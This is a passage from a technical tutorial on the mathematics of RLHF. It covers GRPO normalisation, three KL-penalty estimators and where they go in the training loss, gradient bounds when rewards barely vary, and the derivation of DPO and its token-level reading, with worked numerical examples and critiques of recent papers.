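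The standard deviation has a larger effect. If rewards are 0 or 1 and the model solves a prompt with probability p, the standard deviation for large groups is √(p(1−p)). Dividing the gradient of p by it gives the gradient of 2·arcsin(√p), so GRPO maximises the average of that function over prompts instead of the average success rate. Prompts that the model solves 1% or 99% of the time get about five times the weight of those it solves half the time.

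The division also changes the optimum on a single prompt. Dividing the rewards but not the penalty by the standard deviation is equivalent to multiplying β by the standard deviation, which changes with the policy. In the running example at β = 1, with exact means and standard deviations and a correct KL gradient, the update can settle at (0.056, 0.194, 0.750), where the effective β is 0.57, instead of at the target policy (0.179, 0.292, 0.529). Normalising the shaped reward R instead would avoid this shift, though it would still reweight the prompts.

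Dividing by the standard deviation also magnifies very small differences in reward. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking KL Regularization in RLHF*, give the example of four responses with rewards alternating between 0.99999 and 1.00001. After normalisation their advantages are ±0.866, so a meaningless difference produces a full-sized update. The paper suggests a minimum value for the standard deviation, such as 0.1 for rewards between 0 and 1. The variant Dr. GRPO subtracts the group mean but does not divide by the standard deviation.

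GRPO also divides each response's contribution by its length (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026, *On the Design of KL-Regularized Policy Gradient Algorithms for LLM Reasoning*). Each token in a wrong answer of 1,000 tokens therefore gets a tenth of the weight of a token in a wrong answer of 100 tokens. Because this factor depends on the response, it changes the expected gradient, and therefore the objective, which a baseline does not.

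### Three estimators of the KL penalty

The penalty KL(π‖π_ref) is itself an average over responses, and developers estimate it from the same samples. Three formulas are in common use, all from a blog post by John Schulman:

- k1 = log( π(y)/π_ref(y) )
- k2 = ½·( log( π(y)/π_ref(y) ) )²
- k3 = π_ref(y)/π(y) − 1 + log( π(y)/π_ref(y) )

k1 is the definition of KL divergence without the averaging. k3 adds π_ref/π − 1, which averages to zero under π and tends to cancel the noise in k1. k2 is a biased estimate that is accurate when the two policies are close.

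An estimator can go into the training code in two places. Placed *in the reward*, it is a plain number that multiplies ∇log π(y), and with k1 this is exactly the gradient derived above. Placed *in the loss*, it becomes a term that the software differentiates directly. The software treats the sampled responses as given, so it misses the fact that changing θ also changes which responses are likely. The full derivative of an average has both parts:

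∇E[k] = E[∇k] + E[k·∇log π]

The loss placement computes only E[∇k], and the reward placement computes only E[k·∇log π]. In *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL*, Tang and Munos (2025) worked out E[∇k] for each estimator when the responses come from the current policy.

For k1, ∇k1 = ∇log π(y), because π_ref is fixed. Its average is zero, so k1 in the loss adds noise and no penalty.

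For k2, the chain rule gives ∇k2 = log(π(y)/π_ref(y))·∇log π(y). This is the correct gradient of the reverse KL.

The gradient of k3 is (1 − π_ref(y)/π(y))·∇log π(y). The term with the 1 averages to zero over samples y from π. In the other term, the sampling probability π(y) cancels the denominator, which leaves −Σ_y π_ref(y)·∇log π(y), the gradient of the forward KL, KL(π_ref‖π).

The running example shows how little the quality of an estimate has to do with the quality of its derivative. At the policy (0.2, 0.2, 0.6) the true divergence is 0.395:

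| Estimator | Average | Standard deviation | Average derivative (A, B, C) |
|---|---|---|---|
| k1 | 0.395 | 0.877 | (0, 0, 0) |
| k2 | 0.462 | 0.203 | (−0.262, −0.160, 0.422) |
| k3 | 0.395 | 0.161 | (−0.300, −0.100, 0.400) |

k3 is the best estimate of the divergence, and only k2, the biased one, has the right derivative. Tang and Munos show that the penalty from k3 is in fact an accident. Multiplying the added term π_ref/π − 1 by any constant λ still gives an unbiased estimate, but the derivative becomes λ times the forward-KL gradient. The strength of the penalty would then depend on a constant that someone chose to reduce noise.

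GRPO puts k3 in the loss. If a whole response is treated as one action, the optimum of GRPO is the forward-penalised policy, which is (0.212, 0.222, 0.566) in the example. Tang and Munos confirmed this by training a tabular policy over 100 actions with k3. The policy approached the forward-penalised optimum rather than π*.

Software usually computes the loss token by token, which gives only part of the gradient, even with k2. A per-token loss ignores how each token affects later tokens, and therefore how far the rest of the response strays from π_ref. With k3, the result isn't the gradient of any divergence between whole responses. The correct version multiplies ∇log π for each token by the sum of k1 over that token and all later ones, as a reinforcement learning algorithm would do for a penalty in the reward.

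The remaining combination, k3 in the reward, has a more serious defect. The two parts of the derivative must add up to the reverse-KL gradient, and the loss part is the forward-KL gradient, so the reward part is the difference between them:

E[k3·∇log π] = ∇KL(π‖π_ref) − ∇KL(π_ref‖π)

Near π_ref the two divergences are almost equal, so the penalty nearly cancels out. Further away, the penalty pushes the policy to increase the forward KL, which it can do by giving very little probability to responses that π_ref favours. The same identity shows that using k3 in both places would be correct.

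### What the choice of estimator does in practice

Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025), in *A Comedy of Estimators*, tried k1 and k3 in both places. They trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on competition mathematics using RLOO, with four values of β between 0.05 and 1:

| | In the reward | In the loss |
|---|---|---|
| k1 | Correct gradient; stable | Zero on average; often unstable |
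| k3 | Reverse minus forward; partial or complete collapse at every β | Forward KL for each token; stable |

Both stable versions performed best with a small β. For Qwen at β = 0.05, k1 in the reward beat k3 in the loss by a relative 6% on mathematics and 19% on college science questions, which were outside the training domain. For Llama, the gains were 16% on mathematics and 4% on the science questions. Shah and colleagues attribute the collapse with k3 in the reward to high bias and variance. The identity above shows that the bias pushes the policy away from π_ref, which suggests a more specific cause.

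Liu and colleagues ran a similar comparison on two Qwen2.5-Math models, with all the estimators in the loss and β = 0.5. These are the 7-billion-parameter model's average scores:

| Training | Mathematics | General reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 19.0 | 15.4 |
| No penalty | 41.4 | 54.1 |
| k1 in the loss | 41.8 | 51.5 |
| k2 in the loss | 29.6 | 24.5 |
| k3 in the loss | 31.4 | 25.5 |

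As the theory predicts, k1 performed about the same as no penalty, and late in training the 7B model drifted even further from π_ref with k1 than with no penalty. k2 kept the model closer to π_ref than k3 did but scored slightly worse.

That seems to contradict Shah and colleagues, who found that the correct gradient gave better scores. But both teams compared estimators at equal β, and the same β restrains the policy by different amounts depending on the estimator. At β = 0.5, either effective penalty lowered the 7B model's mathematics score by at least ten points, so the estimator that restrained the model less had an advantage. A fairer test would tune β separately for each estimator, or compare scores at equal divergence from π_ref. Tang and Munos plotted reward against divergence for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, and k3 in the loss gave much the same curve as the correct gradient.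 They suggest that this was because the policy had stayed close enough to π_ref for the forward and reverse divergences to be nearly equal.

The difference shows up when the two policies are far apart. Tang and Munos also trained the 8B model to imitate a 70B model by minimising the KL divergence between them. A per-token k3 loss made little progress, and a per-token loss with the correct derivative did better. The full sequence-level gradient was faster still, especially with a leave-one-out baseline.

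Liu and colleagues explain why k3 works poorly in the loss when the policy is far from π_ref. The correct gradient multiplies ∇log π(y) by log(π/π_ref), whereas k3 in the loss multiplies it by 1 − π_ref/π. When a response is 100 times as likely under π as under π_ref, the correct multiplier is 4.6 and k3's is 0.99. When it is 100 times less likely, they are −4.6 and −99. The correction from k3 is therefore too weak for responses that have become much more likely than under π_ref, and too strong for sampled responses that have become much less likely. k3 can also estimate the divergence itself poorly. Liu and colleagues tested this on a narrow bell curve and a wide one, whose divergence is 1.134. In four runs of 10,000 samples each, k1 gave estimates between 1.126 and 1.135, while k3 gave estimates between 0.66 and 0.98 because its variance in this case is infinite.

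All these results concern responses from the current policy. Large training runs often generate responses with a slightly older copy of the model, and the penalty must then be weighted by π/π_old, just as the reward is. Zhang and colleagues show that GRPO's gradient is biased because its KL term lacks this weight. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* notes that k2 is also biased off-policy, though generally less than k1 or k3, and proposes reporting the value of k3 while using the derivative of k2. Even a biased penalty can help. When Shah and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model on responses from policies up to 20 updates old, training was unstable without a penalty but stable with either k1 in the reward or k3 in the loss. According to Lambert, many developers of reasoning models nevertheless omit the penalty.

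### When rewards barely vary

A correct gradient can still be too small to be useful. In the pairwise form, two responses with the same shaped reward contribute nothing, so when a policy's likely responses all have about the same shaped reward, the gradient is close to zero, however bad those responses are.

Razin, Zhou and colleagues proved a bound on the gradient of expected reward for one prompt. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, extended it to the regularised objective:

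‖∇J‖ ≤ 6·M^(1/3)·L·G·Var(R)^(1/3)

The variance is over responses from the current policy. L is the maximum response length, G measures how sensitive the model's logits are to its parameters, and M > 1 is a bound on the size of the shaped rewards. A simpler argument gives a stronger result. Subtract E[R] as a baseline and apply the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, which bounds the gradient by the standard deviation of R times the root-mean-square length of ∇log π(y). The contributions of different tokens to ∇log π(y) are uncorrelated and each has a mean square of at most G², so

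‖∇J‖ ≤ √L·G·Std(R)

Suppose that π_ref in the running example were (0.998, 0.001, 0.001). The expected reward would be 0.003 out of a possible 2, and at β = 0.1 the target policy would almost always generate C. But the gradient at π_ref would be (−0.0030, 0.0010, 0.0020), about 1/120 as long as with the original π_ref. Sampling would make learning even harder, because about 98% of groups of eight responses would consist entirely of A and give an RLOO estimate of exactly zero. A small gradient can also be a good sign, because the gradient is zero at π*, where R is constant and training should stop.

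PPO has the same problem. Razin and colleagues show that its gradient satisfies the same kind of bound, with an extra term that is zero at the start of each batch. Optimisers such as Adam don't help either, because they rescale the gradient of the whole batch, so prompts with low variance still contribute little compared with the others. GRPO divides by the standard deviation separately for each prompt, which partly compensates. In the example, this reduces the 120-fold loss to about 11-fold, but it also changes the objective.

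In the 2023 experiments, three of the seven datasets in a text-generation benchmark had many prompts on which the pretrained model's rewards were low and nearly constant, and reinforcement learning barely improved those rewards. Higher learning rates, higher sampling temperatures and entropy bonuses did not help enough. A short phase of supervised fine-tuning first worked better because it made good responses likely enough to sample. On some datasets, reinforcement learning after fine-tuning on 1% of the prompts reached 96% of the reward it reached after fine-tuning on all of them.

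Developers usually judge reward models by accuracy, the share of pairs that a model ranks correctly. Accuracy ignores the size of the gaps between scores, which affects the gradient. In the 2025 paper, Razin and colleagues prove that a perfectly accurate reward model can make training arbitrarily slow if it gives nearly equal scores to all the responses the policy is likely to produce. They then trained a 2.8-billion-parameter model against several reward models on the same overall scale, using the scores of a high-quality reward model as the true reward in place of human judgement. After one epoch, the gain in true reward correlated at 0.83 with the variance of the rewards under the initial policy, and at −0.28 with accuracy on that policy's responses. These correlations come from only a handful of reward models, one of which they built to be accurate but nearly flat. Early in training,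 some of the learned reward models increased the true reward faster than training on the true reward itself did. With longer training, that advantage can reverse as the policy begins to exploit the learned model's errors.

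## Direct preference optimisation derived from the optimal policy

Two-stage RLHF fits a reward model to comparisons, then uses it to train a policy. We don't need the separate reward model, because we can invert the formula for π* to recover the reward from π* and π_ref.

### From the optimal policy to a loss

The derivation, due to Rafailov and colleagues, starts by taking logs in the formula for π* and solving for the reward:

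r(x,y) = β·log( π*(y|x)/π_ref(y|x) ) + β·log Z(x)

The first term is the implicit reward of π*. In the running example at β = 1, it is −1.027 for A, −0.027 for B and 0.973 for C. Adding log Z = 1.027 to each gives the true rewards 0, 1 and 2.

We can't compute Z(x) for a language model, but it is the same for every response to a prompt, so it cancels from the reward difference in the Bradley–Terry model:

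P(y ≻ y′ | x) = σ( β·log( π*(y|x)/π_ref(y|x) ) − β·log( π*(y′|x)/π_ref(y′|x) ) )

This expresses the labellers' choices in terms of π* alone. The last step replaces the unknown π* with a trainable policy π_θ and looks for the θ that makes the recorded choices most probable. With r̂(x,y) = β·log( π_θ(y|x)/π_ref(y|x) ), the DPO loss is

L_DPO(θ) = −E[ log σ( r̂(x,y_w) − r̂(x,y_l) ) ]

The DPO loss is the reward-model loss from two-stage RLHF with r̂ in place of r_φ. Computing it for a labelled pair requires only four log-probabilities, one for each response under each of π_θ and π_ref. At the start of training π_θ = π_ref, so every implicit reward is zero and the loss on every pair is log 2 ≈ 0.693. At π*, the loss is 0.127 on a pair where the labeller chose C over A and 2.127 on a pair where the labeller chose A over C.

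The loss contains no KL term; the constraint enters implicitly through π_ref (*A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization*, 2025). β controls its strength by setting how far the probabilities must move to express a given reward gap. To fit a gap of 1, the policy must multiply the reference odds between the two responses by e^(1/β), which is 1.1 at β = 10 and about 22,000 at β = 0.1.

Rafailov and colleagues prove that any reward can be written as β·log(π/π_ref), up to a constant that depends only on the prompt. Adding such a constant changes neither the preference probabilities nor the optimal policy. Among rewards that differ only in this way, exactly one satisfies Σ_y π_ref(y|x)·exp(r(x,y)/β) = 1, which makes log Z zero, and DPO learns that one. The derivation also extends to rankings of several responses under the Plackett–Luce model, a generalisation of Bradley–Terry, because Z cancels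 there too.

### The minimiser with unlimited data

Suppose that labellers see the pair {y, y′} with probability μ(y,y′), and that each pair comes up so often that both possible labels appear in their true proportions. Write p = σ(r(y) − r(y′)) for the true preference probability and q = σ(r̂(y) − r̂(y′)) for the one the policy implies. The average DPO loss for the prompt is then

L(π) = Σ μ(y,y′)·( −p·log q − (1−p)·log(1−q) ) = Σ μ(y,y′)·( H(p) + KL(p‖q) )

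where the sum runs over pairs, H(p) is the entropy of the label and KL(p‖q) is the divergence between two coin tosses with those probabilities. The policy can't change H(p), and KL(p‖q) is zero only if q = p. So L(π) is smallest when the gap in implicit rewards equals the gap in true rewards for every pair that μ includes. A tabular policy can be π*, which meets this condition.

No other policy meets it if μ includes every pair. In that case r̂ and r differ by a constant c, so π(y) = π_ref(y)·exp(r(y)/β)·exp(c/β), and since the probabilities sum to 1, π must be π*. The weights μ affect how much each mismatch costs but not where the minimum is:

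| Policy (A, B, C) | Loss, pairs equally common | Loss, 80% A–B, 10% each other pair |
|---|---|---|
| π_ref = (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) | 0.693 | 0.693 |
| (0.2, 0.2, 0.6) | 0.526 | 0.583 |
| π* = (0.179, 0.292, 0.529) | 0.510 | 0.561 |

The proof uses these assumptions:

- Labels follow the Bradley–Terry model, with the same reward r that appears in J.
- π_ref gives every response a non-zero probability.
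- The policy is tabular, or can at least represent π*.
- The comparisons cover every pair of responses.
- There is enough data for the labels on each pair to match their true probabilities.
- Training reaches the minimum.

The fourth is stronger than necessary. The comparisons only need to link all the responses, as A–B and B–C do, because the gaps add up along the chain. But if labellers compare only A and B, every policy with π(B)/π(A) = 1.63 minimises the loss, whether it gives C a probability of 0.001 or 0.999.

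The assumptions don't require the compared responses to come from π_ref, but Rafailov and colleagues recommend it. When the model that generated a dataset isn't available, they make a substitute π_ref by fine-tuning on the preferred responses. With unlimited data, the choice of π_ref matters only because it changes π*.

"Direct Preference Optimization: Your Language Model is Secretly a Reward Model" also tests how well DPO optimises J on a task with a known reward. GPT-2-large continued film reviews, and a sentiment classifier supplied both the reward and the preference labels. Across 22 training runs with several methods and settings, DPO earned the highest reward at every divergence from π_ref, beating even a version of PPO that trained on the classifier's scores directly. No policy earns more reward at a given KL than the π* for some β, so DPO's advantage can't come from a better target,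 and the PPO runs must have stopped short of the optimum. The experiment doesn't test the theorem, because the classifier always chose the response with the higher score, whereas Bradley–Terry labellers sometimes choose the other one.

### Four quantities a loss can match

DPO reaches π* by matching preference probabilities, but a loss could match something else. Su and colleagues sort methods by the quantity that they match:

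| Quantity matched | Typical loss | Information needed | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy | KL(π‖π*) | Rewards of sampled responses | PPO-based RLHF, soft actor-critic |
| Reward | ( r̂ + β·log Z − r )² | Rewards and Z | Direct reward optimisation (DRO) |
| Reward difference | ( Δr̂ − Δr )² | Differences between rewards | Step-level value preference optimisation (SVPO) |
| Preference probability | KL(p‖q) | Labels only | DPO |

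Each loss in the table needs less information about the reward than the one above it. Su and colleagues also place identity preference optimisation (IPO) in the third row, though it fits loosely, because it replaces Δr with a fixed number that depends only on which response won.

They prove that the losses in all four rows have the same target when the responses come from the current policy. DPO trains on a fixed dataset, and they argue that its target is therefore not π*, contrary to the original paper. Their proof writes the on-policy version of the loss as the DPO loss plus two terms. One is zero only if the current policy matches the distribution that generated the data, and the other is the average of −H(p) over the current policy's pairs.

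The decomposition is correct, but the conclusion doesn't follow, because two functions can differ almost everywhere and still have their minimum in the same place. In the running example with equally common pairs, the on-policy loss at π* is 0 and the DPO loss is 0.510, and both are minimum values. An appendix to the same paper shows that the gradient of the DPO loss is zero at π*, with the caveat that this point might not be the global minimum. For the softmax policies that the paper assumes, it must be the global minimum, because the DPO loss is convex in the logits and every stationary point of a convex function is a global minimum. The loss is convex because the gap in implicit rewards is a linear function of the logits and −log σ is convex.

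If anything, the on-policy loss has the less reliable target. A policy that always generates A has zero on-policy loss, because every pair is A against A and both p and q are one half. The same is true of every policy that drops some responses and keeps the rest in the same proportions as π*. A fixed dataset that covers all the responses rules out these policies. The worry about fixed data is justified when the dataset is small or the model can't represent π*, but those cases violate the proof's assumptions, and the problem isn't specific to Su and colleagues' extra terms.

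### When the target policy favours the rejected response

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) challenge the equivalence from another direction in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*. Let δ_π = log π(y_w) − log π(y_l), which is positive when π makes the preferred response the more likely of the two. The formula for π* gives

δ_π* = δ_ref + Δr/β

where δ_ref is the value for π_ref and Δr = r(y_w) − r(y_l). If δ_ref is below −Δr/β, then δ_π* is negative, and the target policy generates the worse response more often than the better one. Yang and colleagues argue that DPO's derivation silently assumes this never happens, and that DPO and RLHF have the same objective only if it doesn't happen for any pair in the data.

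In the running example, π_ref gives C probability 0.2 and A probability 0.5, so δ_ref for C over A is log(0.2/0.5) = −0.916. The reward gap is 2.

| β | Δr/β | δ_π* | π*(C) | π*(A) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1.084 | 0.529 | 0.179 |
| 2.18 | 0.916 | 0 | 0.339 | 0.339 |
| 10 | 0.2 | −0.716 | 0.227 | 0.465 |

At β = 10, the policy that maximises J generates A twice as often as C, even though labellers prefer C 88% of the time. This happens because the strong penalty in the regularised objective keeps the policy close to π_ref. Two-stage RLHF with a perfect reward model and a perfect optimiser would produce the same policy.

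DPO's derivation works here as well. At β = 10 the implicit rewards of π* still differ by 2, which gives the correct preference probability of 0.881. The algebra does not depend on the sign of δ_π*, as Yang and colleagues concede in an appendix. They still maintain that the objectives differ, because the DPO loss on a pair keeps falling as δ_π grows, so DPO's optimum is at infinity rather than at π*.

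That is true of a single label, but not of the population loss. The proof takes π*, raises the odds of y_w over y_l, and shows that the loss on this pair falls. It leaves out the labellers who chose the other response. Suppose the implicit gap between C and A rises from 2 to 3. The loss falls from 0.127 to 0.049 on the 88.1% of labels that favour C, but rises from 2.127 to 3.049 on the 11.9% that favour A. The average rises from 0.365 to 0.406. This step of the proof also doesn't use the condition on δ_ref, so if the step were valid, π* would never be DPO's optimum, which contradicts the other half of the theorem. With only one label per pair, the loss does push the gap towards infinity, but this happens for every δ_ref and results from limited data.

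Yang and colleagues report that π* would favour the rejected response in 45.5% of pairs, with Llama-3-8B-Instruct as π_ref and β = 0.1. This figure probably reflects the measure more than the model. δ_ref had a standard deviation of 46.7, while Δr/β averaged 0.20, so the result depends almost entirely on which response is more likely under π_ref. Length alone can determine that, since 50 extra tokens with a typical probability of 0.4 lower a response's log-probability by 46. A good answer that is longer than a bad one will usually be less likely as an exact string, which doesn't mean that the model tends to write bad answers. An average Δr/β of 0.20 also implies an average reward gap of only 0.02. A gap that small on the Bradley–Terry scale would mean that labellers chose almost at random, so the scores were probably not on that scale.

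**The constrained remedy.** Yang and colleagues propose constrained preference optimisation (CPO), which adds γ·E[δ_π] to J to reward policies that make preferred responses more likely than rejected ones. They turn this into a loss by subtracting a margin from the gap in the DPO loss:

−E[ log σ( r̂(y_w) − r̂(y_l) − γ·( 1/π_ref(y_w) + 1/π_ref(y_l) ) ) ]

For C against A at β = 10, the margin is 7γ, and C becomes as likely as A when γ = 1.02. The implicit reward gap is then 9.16 instead of 2, so it no longer estimates what labellers prefer. Lowering β to 2.18 would also make the two equally likely, without changing the form of the objective. In practice, a whole response can easily have a probability of 10⁻²⁰, and with γ = 0.25, the value used in the experiments, the margin would exceed 10¹⁹ and dominate the loss. The implementation presumably rescales these probabilities.

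CPO outperformed DPO when both started from Llama-3-8B-Instruct. It won 32.6% of comparisons on Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult user queries, compared with 28.9% for DPO. On AlpacaEval 2, another test of chat responses, CPO's length-controlled win rate was 26.6%, compared with 25.1% for DPO. The gap was much larger when the researchers deliberately degraded π_ref by fine-tuning it on rejected responses from 20% to 40% of the dataset. In those experiments, DPO's length-controlled win rate was between 15% and 17%, and CPO's was between 24% and 28%.

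These results show that a bad reference policy hurts DPO and that a margin can help. They don't show that DPO has departed from J, because J also keeps the policy close to π_ref. A comparison with two-stage RLHF from the same bad reference would show whether the harm comes from J itself or from DPO departing from it, but the experiments include only DPO and CPO. The paper also derives E-CPOC, a variant with hard constraints, but doesn't test it.

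### From responses to tokens

So far each response has been a single action. Treating each token as an action instead gives the same policy and shows how a reward for a whole response translates into preferences over individual tokens.

Let the state s be the prompt plus the tokens so far, a the next token, and s′ the state after appending a. Each token may receive a reward r(s,a), though in RLHF usually only the last one does. The log-probability of a response is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, so the KL penalty splits into one term per token.

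We can find the best policy by working backwards. At the last token this is the one-step problem again, so the best policy is π_ref tilted by exp(r/β), and its value is β·log Z for that state. Call this value V*(s). One token earlier, choosing a earns r(s,a) now and V*(s′) later, so the same solution applies with the sum of the two as the reward. Repeating this back to the prompt gives

Q*(s,a) = r(s,a) + V*(s′)

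V*(s) = β·log Σ_a π_ref(a|s)·exp( Q*(s,a)/β )

π*(a|s) = π_ref(a|s)·exp( ( Q*(s,a) − V*(s) )/β )

with V* = 0 once the response has ended. In reinforcement learning, a Q-function gives the total future reward that follows from an action. This one is called *soft* because V* is a smooth average over the next tokens rather than the value of the best one, which it approaches as β goes to 0.

To split the running example into tokens, let A be the sequence "u s", B be "v s" and C be "v t". The reference policy chooses u or v with equal probability. After u it always continues with s, and after v it chooses s with probability 0.6 and t with probability 0.4. The three responses then have their usual probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. At β = 1:

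| State | Token | π_ref | Q* | π* | β·log(π*/π_ref) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | u | 0.5 | 0 | 0.179 | −1.027 |
| Start | v | 0.5 | 1.523 | 0.821 | 0.496 |
| After v | s | 0.6 | 1 | 0.356 | −0.523 |
| After v | t | 0.4 | 2 | 0.644 | 0.477 |

The value after v is log(0.6·e + 0.4·e²) = 1.523, and the value at the start is log Z = 1.027. Multiplying the probabilities along each path recovers π*. For example, C has probability 0.821 · 0.644 = 0.529.

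Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024) use this recursion in *From r to Q\** to reinterpret DPO. Rearranging the formulas gives the implicit reward of one token:

β·log( π*(a|s)/π_ref(a|s) ) = Q*(s,a) − V*(s) = r(s,a) + V*(s′) − V*(s)

When we sum over the tokens of a response, the V* terms cancel in pairs, leaving the total reward minus V* at the prompt. Two responses to the same prompt share this V* term, so it drops out of the Bradley–Terry difference just as β·log Z did. The resulting loss is the ordinary DPO loss with its log-probabilities written as sums over tokens. Training doesn't change, but we can now interpret the trained model as a Q-function. The paper includes β·log π_ref in Q*, and with that convention β times the model's logits are its Q-values, up to a constant for each state.

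The last column of the table shows the effect on credit assignment. C's reward of 2 comes only at the end, but about half of its implicit reward of 0.973 is assigned to the first token, v, which makes C reachable. DPO can learn this assignment from labels on whole responses.

However, we can't tell from comparisons of complete responses which token earned the reward. Suppose v and t each earned 1, instead of t earning 2. The totals for A, B and C would be unchanged, and so would the preferences, π* and every number in the last column. Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues treat such rewards as equivalent because they differ only by a term Φ(s′) − Φ(s) for some function Φ of the state. They show that DPO can represent at least one reward function from every set of equivalent ones.

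The cancellation also depends on the chosen token determining the next state. If a user or a search tool adds text, Q* contains an average over possible next states, so the V* terms no longer cancel along any particular conversation. The paper suggests applying DPO to multi-turn dialogue and web-browsing agents, which would require accounting for this randomness.

### Evidence for the token-level reading

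The direct evidence for credit assignment is a small set of examples. Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues used DPO to train a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model to summarise Reddit posts. In one post, the writer had been offered an entry-level job with a salary of 38k. The researchers altered a correct summary to say that the offer was 250k for a management position. The model's implicit rewards were low on the wrong words and changed little elsewhere.

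They also tested the prediction that beam search, which extends several of the most probable partial responses in parallel, should improve a DPO model's answers. The prediction follows because β·log π*(y) equals r(y) + β·log π_ref(y) minus a constant, so the most probable response under π* is the one with the best combination of reward and reference probability. With five beams, the win rate against the dataset's preferred summaries rose by 10 to 15%, as judged by GPT-4 on 256 prompts. With more beams, the summaries became far too long and the win rate fell, much as it does when a policy exploits errors in a learned reward. Beam search can also improve other language models, so the prediction isn't very specific to DPO.

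A third result explains a pattern that surprised many users of DPO: the probability of the preferred responses often falls during training. For any policy,

E_ref[ β·log( π(y)/π_ref(y) ) ] = −β·KL(π_ref‖π)

where the average is over responses from π_ref. The right-hand side is negative for every policy except π_ref, so the average implicit reward of those responses must fall. In the running example it is −0.327 at π*, even though C's is positive. Developers often create π_ref by fine-tuning on the preferred responses, and to the extent that π_ref reproduces their distribution, the identity applies to them too. Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues found that the decline largely disappeared when they skipped this fine-tuning. The identity concerns an average, so it doesn't explain why the probability of any particular good response should fall.

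### Q-learning and the policy gradient

Well before DPO, Schulman, Chen and Abbeel (2017) showed in *Equivalence Between Policy Gradients and Soft Q-Learning* that fitting a soft Q-function by least squares can be equivalent to following the policy gradient.

In the one-step case, let q(y) be a trainable estimate of the reward, and let the policy be the one that would be optimal if q were correct: π(y) = π_ref(y)·exp( (q(y) − v)/β ), where v is β times the log of the normalising sum. Then q = v + r̂. Q-learning minimises ½·E[(q(y) − r(y))²]. If the responses come from π, and we hold them fixed while differentiating, the gradient is

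E[ ( β·∇log π(y) + ∇v )·( v + r̂(y) − r(y) ) ] = −β·∇J(π) + ( v − J(π) )·∇v

The first term is the policy gradient multiplied by −β. The sign is negative because Q-learning minimises a loss, while the policy gradient is used to maximise an objective. The second term corrects v, the estimate of the current policy's value.

If q starts at 0 for all three responses in the running example, then π = π_ref and v = 0. A descent step on the squared error then moves q in the direction (0, 0.3, 0.4), which is the sum of the policy gradient (−0.35, 0.09, 0.26) and the correction (0.35, 0.21, 0.14). If q starts at 0.7 for all three instead, v equals J(π_ref), so the correction is zero and the step direction is exactly the policy gradient.

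Schulman and colleagues extend the result to many steps, where Q-learning matches an actor–critic method, which trains a policy and a value estimate together. They also built a Q-learning algorithm whose learning on Atari games closely followed that of A3C, a well-known actor–critic method. *A short variational proof of equivalence between policy gradients and soft Q learning* (2017) gives a shorter proof of the weaker result that the two approaches have the same optimum.

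The gradients are equal only if the responses are sampled from the current policy. DPO eliminates v by taking differences, but it uses responses from a fixed dataset and fits labels instead of rewards. So although DPO has the same optimum as J, it does not in general follow J's gradient.

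## How preference-loss gradients compare with the policy gradient

The DPO loss and J can give different update steps from the same policy, even when they have the same optimum. Comparing their gradients shows how large the difference is and where it comes from.

### The gradient of the DPO loss

For one labelled pair the loss is −log σ( r̂(y_w) − r̂(y_l) ). The derivative of −log σ(z) is −(1 − σ(z)), and ∇r̂(y) = β·∇log π(y) because π_ref is fixed. The descent direction for the pair, which Guo, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On the Role of Preference Variance in Preference Optimization*, also use, is therefore

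β·( 1 − σ( r̂(y_w) − r̂(y_l) ) )·( ∇log π(y_w) − ∇log π(y_l) )

Each preference label pushes probability from the rejected response to the preferred one. The push is stronger the less likely that label was under the implicit rewards.

Now average over many labels for the same pair {y, y′}. Let p = σ(Δr) be the share of labellers who prefer y, and q = σ(Δr̂) the share that the policy implies. The labels for y push towards it with total strength p(1 − q), and the others push back with strength (1 − p)q. The difference is p − q, so over all pairs

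−∇L_DPO = β·E_μ[ ( σ(Δr) − σ(Δr̂) )·( ∇log π(y) − ∇log π(y′) ) ]

The pairwise policy gradient derived earlier is

∇J = ½·E_π[ ( Δr − Δr̂ )·( ∇log π(y) − ∇log π(y′) ) ]

Apart from the constant in front, the gradients differ in two ways. DPO takes its pairs from the data distribution μ, whereas the policy gradient takes them from the current policy. DPO also passes both reward gaps through the logistic function before subtracting.

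At the start of training in the running example, with pairs drawn from π_ref, only the logistic function matters. The implicit gaps are all zero, so each pair moves this much probability score towards its better response:

| Pair | DPO | Policy gradient | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| B over A | 0.069 | 0.15 | 0.46 |
| C over B | 0.028 | 0.06 | 0.46 |
| C over A | 0.076 | 0.20 | 0.38 |

Adding these up gives (−0.145, 0.042, 0.104) for DPO and (−0.35, 0.09, 0.26) for the policy gradient. The logistic function is steepest at zero, where its slope is ¼, and flattens on both sides, so a gap of 2 contributes less than twice as much as a gap of 1. B appears only in pairs with a gap of 1, and its DPO component is 0.46 times its policy-gradient component. A and C each appear in pairs with both gaps, and their ratios are 0.42 and 0.40. If all the gaps were tiny, every ratio would be β/2, which is 0.5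 here.

The two directions are only 2° apart, so DPO's first step in this example is a shorter version of the policy gradient's.

### Which difference matters more

The comparison changes once the policy has moved. At (0.2, 0.2, 0.6), the policy already gives C too much probability, so the policy gradient lowers it. We can vary the loss and the source of the pairs separately and measure the angle between each resulting gradient and the policy gradient. The squared loss in this table, ½(Δr − Δr̂)², leaves out the logistic function.

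| Loss | Pairs from | Direction (A, B, C) | Angle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared | Current policy | (−0.036, 0.160, −0.125) | 0° |
| DPO | Current policy | (−0.008, 0.029, −0.021) | 3° |
| Squared | π_ref | (−0.144, 0.207, −0.063) | 30° |
| DPO | π_ref | (−0.032, 0.042, −0.011) | 34° |

Here the source of the pairs matters about ten times as much as the logistic function. The policy generates C 60% of the time, so most of its own pairs include C, and the policy gradient mainly corrects C's excess probability. Pairs from π_ref mostly compare A with B, so when DPO trains on them, most of the probability B gains comes from A.

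Old or external data can also help. When π_ref is (0.998, 0.001, 0.001), the policy gradient nearly vanishes because almost every sample is A. But if a dataset contains the three pairs equally often, DPO's first step is (−0.204, 0, 0.204) for any π_ref. The dataset supplies good responses that the policy would almost never generate, though someone has to have found them first.

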